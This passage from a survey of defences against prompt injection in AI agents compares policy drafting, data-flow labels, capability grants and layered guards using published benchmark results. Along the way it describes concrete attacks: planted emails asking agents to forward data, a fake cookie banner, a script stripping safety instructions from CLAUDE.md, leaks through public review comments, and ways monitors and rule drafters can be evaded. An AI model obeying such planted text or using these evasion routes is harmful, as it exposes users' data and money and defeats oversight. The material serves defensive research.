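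Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a prototype that uses a model to write a new policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and email addresses, but not the emails themselves. For a request to answer urgent work emails, it wrote rules that allowed messages from the user to work addresses if the subject contained "urgent", and forbade deleting anything. An attacker can't easily get text to this model, so the main danger is that it writes a bad rule.

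An agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy, and none with a fixed rule against all changes. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that a policy drafted before the agent has read anything can't account for what such emails will legitimately require.

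*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by letting the model revise the policy during the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the drafting model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack.

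Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Before a new policy P′ takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. In this example, one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Obeying it would require a tool for sending email, and allowing that tool would expand the policy, so somebody would have to approve the update. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval.

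Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert agents from tasks such as paying bills. To simulate a careless user, they had Progent approve every expansion automatically. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. Because every expansion was approved, the solver's check prevented nothing in this test. The rate was low because the drafting model wrote narrow rules and disregarded planted text. The first policy without updates reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%.

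*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool's result contains hostile text. The solver prevents this only if the reviewer refuses the expansion. If the reviewer is a guard model, it is again a granting guard and can be a confused deputy.

Automatic narrowing also has a weakness. In the Slack example, the approved expansion lets the agent post to anyone until it has looked up the user's account name. If planted text led the drafting model to treat Eve's account as the user's, limiting posts to Eve would count as a narrowing and take effect without approval. The solver compares only the sets of permitted calls, not the model's reason for proposing the change.

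In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reran Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the drafter. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. An attack aimed at the drafter succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the instruction as routine also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the attack may have been weak.

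### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

Data-flow tracking records the origin of each value and carries that record along as the agent uses the value. The best-known system of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One of the tasks in AgentDojo asks an agent to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

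1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the account and the amount, and sends the money.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. A separate model reads the bill and returns the account and the amount. It has no tools and can't change the program.
4. The interpreter labels both values with their source and with who may read them. The labels follow the values into anything computed from them.
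5. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might, for example, require the user's confirmation before a payment to an account that came from a file.

If the bill contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the email isn't sent, because the program has no such step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity, which means the attacker can't change which steps run or in what order. A forged bill can still supply a false account number, and CaMeL relies on the labels and the policy to catch that.

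The labels supply the fact ScopeGate lacks in the case of the two approved accounts. They would also show where the name of the cancelled job in Anthropic's log came from.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. They also list what it leaves unprotected. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves demonstrated two ways for information to leak despite the labels, one of which uses an error that the attacker triggers. CaMeL also isn't designed to protect the text an agent gives its user, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary.

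The initial labels also have to be right. CaMeL treats what the user types as trusted, but a user may paste in a stranger's text. The session summaries that Fei and colleagues studied create a similar problem because they count as user messages.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points on AgentDojo looks small, but Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of that benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all do. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. Without any attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

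| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 0% | 3% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its plan was final before the agent had read the checkout page. Progent can add permissions later, but its drafting model had trouble choosing the right ones from about 33 tools. The model's mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard to plan, so this result doesn't show how much everyday work CaMeL could handle. The models tested are also old, and newer ones would probably draft better rules for Progent.

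A planner can sometimes prepare for what it hasn't seen by writing a program with many branches, such as one for when a cookie banner appears. Foerster and colleagues used this approach to adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their average program had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without this protection, the protected version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) improves on this by merging five candidate plans into one program. The new system completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier one.

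But attackers can also target each branch. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The attacker chose where the click landed without violating control-flow integrity, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie banners.

Some requests require untrusted text to influence what the agent does. Narisetty and colleagues give the example "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar". Existing systems ask the user to confirm such actions, so they again rely on the tired human approver that guard models were meant to replace.

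### Authority checks at each step

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to keep fixed limits on an agent's authority while letting the agent choose its steps as it goes. It is based on the principle that outside content may inform an agent but may not authorize it. For example, a web page can describe an address as an "audit" endpoint, but this doesn't give the agent the right to send reports there.

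For each tool call, AIRGuard records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect, and the content that most directly prompted it. It compares these with a record of who granted authority, what that authority covers and when it expires. Only the user or a trusted policy can grant authority, and a step can have less authority than the whole task, but never more. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive actions and can inspect, sandbox or block those it rates as high-risk, but a low risk estimate can't authorize an action that the record doesn't cover. A log of earlier steps helps it catch sequences such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server.

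Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks, many of them hidden in add-on skills and helper scripts, and 50 harmless tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 88% to 84%. That share fell further on DTAP-150, which has 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance and law. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it dropped from 94% to 76%, while successful attacks fell from 18% to 6%. MELON, the defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request, did worse, with only 42% of harmless tasks completed.

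Enforcing the limits in code prevented more attacks than stating them in the prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, adding AIRGuard's policy to the agent's prompt reduced the attack success rate only from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy outside the model reduced the rate to 4%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 86% to 75%.

One attack used a script that was supposed to package an add-on but also removed safety instructions from a project's CLAUDE.md file. AIRGuard blocked it without having to determine what the script did, because the task did not authorize running programs. The same limit would block a harmless packaging script, which may be why some harmless tasks failed. AIRGuard still depends on judgement in places. Of the 17 AgentTrap attacks that succeeded against two GPT agents, 11 got through because AIRGuard had not classified the decisive action as risky.

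### How strict the rules have to be

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared four sets of fixed rules on 13 tasks. They worked out how many of 33 attack variants each set would let through, then ran 156 attacks per set against each of two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| What the rules check | Variants let through, of 33 | Successful attacks, 1.5B model | Successful attacks, 7B model |
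| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The tool's name | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| The values, with simple tests | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| The values, with tests that resist disguises | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Whether the task needs this exact action, and where confidential data goes | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Checking only the tool's name is close to the default that Mellafe Zuvic found in the frameworks. The simple value tests fail when an attacker writes a value in a form that fools them. For example, a rule that looks for `@work.com` anywhere in an address also accepts `eve@work.com.example.net`. The two kinds of value test performed alike against the real models because those attacks didn't disguise values in this way.

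The strictest rules let through 14 attacks in total, all on the same task. The agent was allowed to write a status report about pressure readings, and planted text led it to write a false one. The agent used the correct file and the correct tool, so no check on either could have stopped these attacks. The low rates are partly a result of the test's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge, because these rules permit exactly the actions that the scoring counts as authorized. In real use, somebody would have to work out the list of authorized actions for each task.

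In one comparison, a model-based defence did better. It marked untrusted text and had a model look for attacks, which stopped all 156 attacks on the 7B agent but let through 10% on the smaller one. None of these attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker who can keep rewording an instruction may eventually get past a detector, but can't change a fixed list of account numbers that way.

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated human approval, using assumptions about reviewer fatigue rather than real reviewers. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests will approve at least one of 25 such requests with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. In the simulation, when a reviewer was the only protection, a fully compromised agent that kept asking always succeeded in taking a severe action. Automatically refusing every request after the first in a session reduced the success rate to 17%. Under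 the strictest rules, no severe action succeeded. Adding a reviewer for actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale.

In the same simulation, missing rules greatly increased harm. Average harm under the strictest set rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 when the chance was 40%.

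### Rules about commands

Fixed rules work best when the dangerous part of a call is a value that someone can list or limit, such as an account, an amount or a recipient. They have the same difficulty with shell commands as guard models do, because a rule that allows `make clean && make` allows it whatever the Makefile contains. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the partly rule-based checker CARE couldn't tell harmful commands from their harmless counterparts either.

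Labels on values don't help much here either. The command may come from the user's own request and the Makefile from the user's own project, so every label can be correct even when `clean` deletes the source code. A rule could require a sandbox for any command that runs a project's scripts, or apply to the effects of a trial run, as in Tether. Neither rule would depend on what the command's text appears to mean.

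## Capabilities that carry permission with the request

In a capability system, a reference to an object also grants the right to use it, so a requester without that right cannot name the object. The request itself must carry the permission, whereas fixed rules and labels are used to check a request after the agent has written it.

### Hardy's solution for the compiler

Hardy proposed giving the compiler two capabilities. It would always hold one for STAT, the statistics file, and the user would supply the other, for the debugging output, when starting the compiler. The compiler would write statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, without handling a file name.

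A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name achieves nothing. A user with legitimate access to another directory can still send output there, which a check on file names would have prevented. The compiler also no longer needs a licence to write to all of SYSX. A bug in the compiler could still send debugging output to STAT, but no user could cause this by choosing a file name, and the other files in SYSX would be safe.

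Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. The company's systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms for naming things and checking permissions. The engineers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

The most developed version of the idea is the object-capability model. Programs and data are objects, and one object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

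- Initial conditions: it holds the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: it creates a new object and receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: its creator gives it some of the creator's own references.
- Introduction: another object, which holds references to both parties, sends it a reference to the third.

All four could occur in the compiler's case. An administrator's program holds a reference to STAT from the start and endows the compiler with it. The user's shell creates an output file, which gives the shell the only reference to it. The shell then introduces the file to the compiler by sending that reference with the request to compile. None of these steps gives the compiler a reference to BILL.

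Since these four ways are the only ones, two objects with no chain of references between them can never come into contact. An auditor can therefore follow the references to work out the most a program could ever reach, without reading its code.

A holder can also pass on less access than it has, which is called attenuation. It creates an intermediary that forwards some messages and refuses others, then hands over a reference to that intermediary. For example, the intermediary might accept requests to read a file but not to write to it. The recipient can attenuate the access further before passing it on, but can't strengthen it, because an intermediary can do no more than the reference it holds allows.

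### Can capabilities be confined and revoked?

Miller and colleagues answer two objections that had circulated in security research for about twenty years. One is that capabilities can't be confined, because anyone who holds a capability can give it to anyone else. This would be true if capabilities were like door keys, which people can copy and hand to anyone they meet. But in an object-capability system, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she holds a reference to Bob. Bob can't get her access if no chain of references leads from her to him.

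A well-known 1984 argument by Boebert seemed to show that this was not enough. Alice works at a low security level and Bob at a high one. Bob may read low-level files but not write to them, because he could leak secrets that way. Alice has a capability to write to a low-level file, and she stores it in that file. Bob reads the file, obtains the capability, and can now write secrets where Alice can read them.

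The attack works only if a capability can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS and nearly all other capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations with separate rights. Bob could read data from the low-level file but not capabilities, so he would get nothing he could use. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument holds for systems where a capability is just a string of bits that the system can't distinguish from any other data being sent.

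The other objection is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues concede this, but show that Alice can still withdraw the access it gives:

1. Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. She creates two linked intermediaries, F and R.
2. She gives Bob a reference to F and keeps R for herself.
3. Bob sends his messages to F, which passes them through R to Carol.
4. To end the access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding. Bob still holds F, but it no longer leads anywhere.

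If Bob has given his access to Ted, Ted also holds only F and loses access at the same moment. Alice has to plan ahead, because she can't withdraw a direct reference to Carol once she has given it to Bob. She also can't make Bob forget what he has already read.

### Capsicum

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added capabilities to an ordinary operating system, FreeBSD, which is a version of Unix. Unix already gives a program a numbered file descriptor for each file it has opened, and one program can pass a descriptor to another. Capsicum wraps descriptors in capabilities with about 60 separate rights, such as reading a file or changing position in it. A program can derive a new capability from an old one only if the new rights are a subset of the old ones.

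A program can then enter capability mode, and neither it nor any program it starts can leave. In this mode it can't open a file by its full path, and can use only the descriptors it already has or later receives. A capability can cover a whole directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the program can open `libc.so.7` inside it, but a request for `../etc/passwd` fails.

Existing programs needed only small changes. Watson and colleagues confined `tcpdump`, a network-monitoring tool with a history of security flaws, with around ten lines of code, and the web browser Chromium with about 100. Confinement added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds to the running time of the compression program `gzip`.

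Hardy had warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Capsicum avoids much of this because a program that enters capability mode permanently loses the ability to open files by path. That restriction is awkward for a coding agent's shell, where nearly every command opens files by name. A capability for the project's directory would suit such an agent, but someone would have to adapt many of the tools it runs.

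### References for a program that handles text

Suppose an agent could act only through references that came with its user's request. A user asks for a summary of a contract and supplies two references, one to the contract and one to the window where the reply should appear. The contract contains a planted instruction to email its terms to a competitor. The agent may well try to obey, but it has no reference to an email service, so it has no authority to send the email.

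A language model reads and writes only text. If its capabilities were secret strings in its context, planted text could cause it to copy one into a web page, where any reader could use it. This would be Boebert's attack with the model in Alice's place. The surrounding software therefore has to hold the capabilities and give the model only labels such as "file 1".

File descriptors already work this way. A program refers to an open file by a number, such as 4, and the operating system keeps a table of what each number means for that program. Learning the number doesn't give anyone else access to the file, and a program that makes up a number gets an error if its table has no such entry. An agent could likewise repeat its labels to a stranger without giving the stranger any access.

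The model would still choose among the references it has. Miller and colleagues point out that a program must keep track of the purpose of each authority it holds, and planted text can interfere with that. In the earlier example, where a recipe website told an agent which payment card to use, the agent could still charge the wrong card if it had references to two cards, but not if it had a reference to only one. The token in Leong's tests had the same weakness inside its permitted folder. Capabilities therefore protect best when a task needs only a few references.

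Few agents have even rough limits of this kind. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which looks at agents that hand work to one another, reports that three of four popular agent frameworks come with no confinement and the fourth has only some.

### DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a capability system for agents that delegate. In its main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent delegates formatting the summary to a second agent, the worker. A planted clause in the contract tells any reader to send certain terms to an outside web address.

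Software outside the model keeps a grant for each agent:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩.

- h is the agent that holds the grant.
- p is the purpose, such as summarizing a contract.
- L is the set of labels on the data it may handle, such as "confidential contract".
- O is the set of operations it may perform, such as reading or sending.
- S is the set of destinations it may send data to.
- d is how many more times the authority may be delegated.
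- r records whether anyone has revoked the grant.

When an agent proposes an action, a monitor checks that the agent holds the grant and that the action's purpose, operation, data labels and destination all fall within it. The monitor also checks that nobody has revoked this grant or any grant it came from. If any check fails, the action doesn't run.

An agent can delegate only by creating a narrower grant. For a parent grant P and a child grant C, the monitor requires

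L_C ⊆ L_P, O_C ⊆ O_P, S_C ⊆ S_P and d_C < d_P,

and the child's purpose must be the same as the parent's or part of it. In the example, the first agent may send data to the user and to an internal destination. It gives the worker permission to transform and send text, with the user as the only destination. If the worker obeys the planted clause, the monitor refuses because the outside address isn't in S. If the first agent tries to add that address to the worker's grant, the monitor refuses to create the grant. If the user cancels the task, every grant below it stops working, including that of a worker that wakes up later to finish a queued job.

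Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on five kinds of office work, such as sorting email and scheduling. They planted instructions in three places, telling the model to send data outside, create a broader grant, or act after cancellation. The combinations gave 45 attacks. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor stopped every one.

Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly written monitor was bound to stop every attack, because each one attempted something the monitor explicitly checks. The two models are also small and old, and a current one would probably propose fewer of these actions. Still, the result shows that the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacks.

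In a harder test, agents could exchange messages and try again after a refusal. Across 90 runs, half of them attacked, Qwen2.5-7B proposed 102 unsafe actions. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and with it running the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. All nine leaks happened during code review, where the agent's normal output is a comment on a repository that outsiders can read.

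Tran-Truong and colleagues also used scripted agents to compare DelegateGuard with simpler defences. The last column of the table covers ten extra attacks. In five, an agent acted after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five, an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

| Defence | Attacked workflows that leaked | Harmless tasks completed | Extra attacks allowed, of 10 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
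| None | 73% | 100% | 10 |
| A fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Labels that limit where data may go | 20% | 100% | 10 |
| Blocking any message that contains the secret | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better than a fixed list of destinations at stopping ordinary leaks, and the list is much simpler to build. DelegateGuard is better at handling cancelled tasks and at distinguishing what an agent may send from where it may send it. These advantages matter mainly for systems where agents delegate a lot or leave work in queues.

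### Why a monitor blind to content can't stop every leak

The code-review leaks reflect a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues prove. Suppose a monitor decides using only the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and history of a grant, and ignores what a message says and how long it is. If the grant permits a destination that outsiders can observe, the monitor can't prevent an agent from leaking a secret there. The argument takes four steps:

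1. Take a harmless message that the monitor permits, such as a public review comment saying "please check the length of this input".
2. Replace its text with details of an unpatched security flaw, and leave everything else the same.
3. The monitor reads none of the text, so the two messages look identical to it. It permitted the first and must permit the second.
4. Anyone watching the repository can now read the secret.

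This has the same form as the earlier argument about `make clean`, where a guard received identical input for a harmless command and a destructive one. A check that reads the message would help because it can distinguish the two.

The proof holds the labels fixed, so it doesn't explain how the secret came to have a permitted label. In code review, the agent needs information about the flaw to do its job, so the label has to be allowed. In some of the other attacks, a compromised agent declared that its message contained no labelled data, and the monitor accepted this. If software attached the labels and carried them along, as CaMeL does, an agent couldn't drop them, but this wouldn't help where the task requires the agent to use the secret.

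The leaks also depend on who can see the destination. Tran-Truong and colleagues added three workflows with outputs that outsiders could read, and 36 of 84 attacks leaked. When they treated every permitted destination as internal, none of the attacks leaked. For many tasks, the simplest fix may be to have the agent write its comment to a private draft.

They recommend adding a content check when the output has to be public, but this is hard to do well. Their own check blocked every message containing the secret, including those that would have properly delivered confidential material to the user who had asked for it, so it stopped four of the five harmless tasks.

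### AgentCap's permission for each call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, give an agent a separate, short-lived permission for each tool call. Before a payment, for example, the agent proposes the call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, then checks the proposal against rules that a person has written. The rules for a bank transfer in their example require that:

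- the declared intent is one of those permitted for transfers
- the agent has already obtained permission to check the balance
- the recipient appears in a trusted source, such as the user's request
- the agent holds no other permission that would be dangerous in combination.

If the proposal passes, the engine signs a token that works for one call within 30 seconds, and only for that agent in that session. A separate gateway checks the token before the transfer runs. When an agent passes a token to a helper, the action and resource stay the same, the number of calls and the time limit cannot increase, and the number of further delegations must decrease. DelegateGuard allows finer restrictions because it can also remove operations and destinations.

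AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and is multiplied by 0.7 after every refusal or suspicious result. The agent loses permission to make changes after two such events, and all its permissions after three. This addresses a weakness of auto mode, which lets an unattended agent continue after repeated refusals.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions:

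| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

Three kinds of attack still succeeded. Some only made the agent write a misleading answer, which involves no tool call. Others changed a value that the rules didn't protect, and others supplied a protected value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Better rules could stop the last two kinds, but someone would first have to notice the omission.

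With GPT-4o and no attack, agents also completed more tasks under AgentCap (78%) than under Progent (68%), in which a model writes the rules for each task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's rules often permitted only the values its model had anticipated. The comparison favours AgentCap, though, because people wrote its rules after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, which nobody could do for a general assistant.

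AgentCap is in one respect further from Hardy's solution than its name suggests, because its agent describes what it wants in text and the policy engine decides whether to issue a token, much as ScopeGate decides whether to allow a call. In Hardy's solution, the user hands over a capability with the request. AgentCap's token limits who can use the permission, when, and how often. It records the action and the resource but not the recipient, so the software that carries the call has to make sure that the payment it sends is the one the engine checked.

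### Authority that every delegate shares

A request may pass through several agents, each with access of its own. Tallam proposes that such a chain should have only the authority that all its members share. If K₀ is the set of capabilities the user holds, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets of the agents that follow, the last agent may use only

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

This prevents the failure in the salary example. The employee's set doesn't include the personnel database, so the intersection doesn't either, even if the agent can access it. Every capability also has an expiry time that no delegate can extend. Each member signs what it passes on so that later members can't alter it.

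Tallam also requires each agent's set to be a subset of the previous agent's. If that always holds, the intersection is the last set, Kₙ, apart from capabilities that have expired. The intersection matters more in systems where agents have their own accounts, because their access doesn't come from the user.

Tallam argues that the rule makes a confused deputy impossible, since the deputy can never exceed its caller's authority. This is true when the caller lacks access, but the rule does not stop planted text from directing the agent to a target within the user's authority. In the GitHub leak, the user could read the private repositories and write to the public one, so an agent holding all of the user's access would have had both rights in the intersection. Only a narrower initial grant, limited to the public repository, would have prevented the leak.

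The intersection rule can also be too strict. Hardy's compiler had to record statistics in STAT, which its users were not allowed to change, so under this rule it couldn't have done so on their behalf. Hardy's solution lets the compiler keep its capability for STAT and use it only to record statistics. A shop's agent that updates stock records when a customer places an order needs the same kind of separate authority.

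### Turning a request into capabilities

All these systems assume that somebody has already decided which capabilities a task needs. In DelegateGuard, a component called the trusted adapter makes this decision using templates. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the initial grants as a "convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked perfectly. It stopped only the 15 attacks that acted after cancellation. Some other mistakes were safe but made the system useless. Leaving out the permission to send, for example, blocked every harmless task.

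A person can choose capabilities without writing any rules if the choice is part of the task. Dragging a file onto an upload button both identifies the file and permits its upload, just as typing `cat < foo.txt` on a command line both identifies a file and gives `cat` access to it. An agent could receive capabilities in the same way, through files the user attaches. This works well for "summarize this contract", but less well for "find out why our sales fell", where the user doesn't know which files matter.

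A model could instead read the request and decide which permissions the request needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests this on 100 office tasks with 15 kinds of permission, such as reading a database or sending external email. A small model trained for the purpose granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from six examples, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%.

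Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. Even so, the small model's choices were much better than giving an agent every permission its department might need. Weighted by risk, department limits alone removed 28% of the permissions a fully privileged agent would hold, and adding the small model raised this to 84%. The permissions are also broad, so an agent allowed to read the database could read any record in it.

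Asking a model for more precise rules brings other errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model asked to write a policy in one step often dropped the detail that made the policy safe. For instance, a rule about "the assigned nurse" became one that admitted every nurse. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong, and some contained no active prohibition. These policies were valid code, so a syntax check wouldn't have found the problem.

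The results are much better when the request is exact. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe PAuth, in which each online service works out for itself which call to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, a model at Chase reads the request and writes down the expected payment as

amount = Citi balance / 4, recipient = Citi.

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else. The model at Chase reads only the user's request, so planted text that the agent finds later can't change the expected payment. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

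Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which the agent could reduce by restating the task and asking the user to confirm. That seems reasonable for a payment, but many people use agents because they don't want to work out the details themselves.

The confused deputy problem can return when the model that chooses the capabilities also reads text from strangers. Suppose a user asks an agent to "deal with the invoices in my inbox". The accounts to pay appear only in the invoices, so nobody can list them beforehand. A model that reads the invoices and then issues payment capabilities has authority that the senders lack, but the senders choose the accounts. If it can't tell a real invoice from a forged one, it meets all three of Hardy's conditions, and the monitor would enforce a grant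 to pay an account the attacker chose. Noyan likewise warns that a poisoned task description would lead the permission model to grant too much.

The user could instead approve each new capability or set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested both approaches with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and the third set rules beforehand of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

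The group with rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions, about 20 percentage points fewer than the group asked to approve every action and 14.5 fewer than the model. Its participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. About 60% of the unwanted actions in this group went ahead, 148 in all, and participants had approved 133 of those when asked. The participants had nothing of their own at stake and might have been more careful with real money. But the study gives little reason to expect that people will write narrow grants when a system asks them to.

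## What a second layer adds and what work suits a guard model

Guards, fixed rules and capabilities all let some harmful actions through, so designers often combine them so that a harmful action has to get past every layer. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% only if the second catches 90% of what the first missed. Often it catches less, because an action that looks harmless to one guard tends to look harmless to the other.

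### When miss rates multiply

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two layers that judge the same input, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of harmful inputs that both layers miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of inputs together miss 1%. At ρ = 0.4, they together miss 4.6%, so the second layer cuts misses by about half rather than by a factor of ten. At ρ = 1, they miss exactly the same inputs and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a correlated second layer still helps if it catches anything the first one misses.

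Adding guards also cannot lower the miss rate below the share of harmful actions that every guard misses. Suppose each guard misses 10% of harmful actions, made up of 5% that look harmless to every guard and 5% that it misses independently of the others. Two guards would then both miss about 5.3% of harmful actions, and three would all miss about 5.0%.

### Human testers and auto mode on the same commands

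Anthropic compared people with auto mode's classifier on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

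| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. If their misses had been independent, the number that both missed would have been about

1,053 × (910/1,053) × (116/1,053) ≈ 100.

At their overall rate, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only 6 and missed 110. A shortfall this large would be unlikely by chance if all the commands were different (p ≈ 0.005), but the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

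The correlation ρ is only about 0.09, but with miss rates of 86% and 11%, it could not have exceeded 0.14 even if the testers had approved everything the classifier allowed. When one layer is much weaker than the other, their misses can therefore overlap heavily even though ρ is small.

The value of a second layer also depends on which layer is already there. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer would have reduced misses from 910 to 110. Adding the human reviewer to the classifier would have reduced them from 116 to 110, and the reviewer would have had to read the prompts in every session to catch those six.

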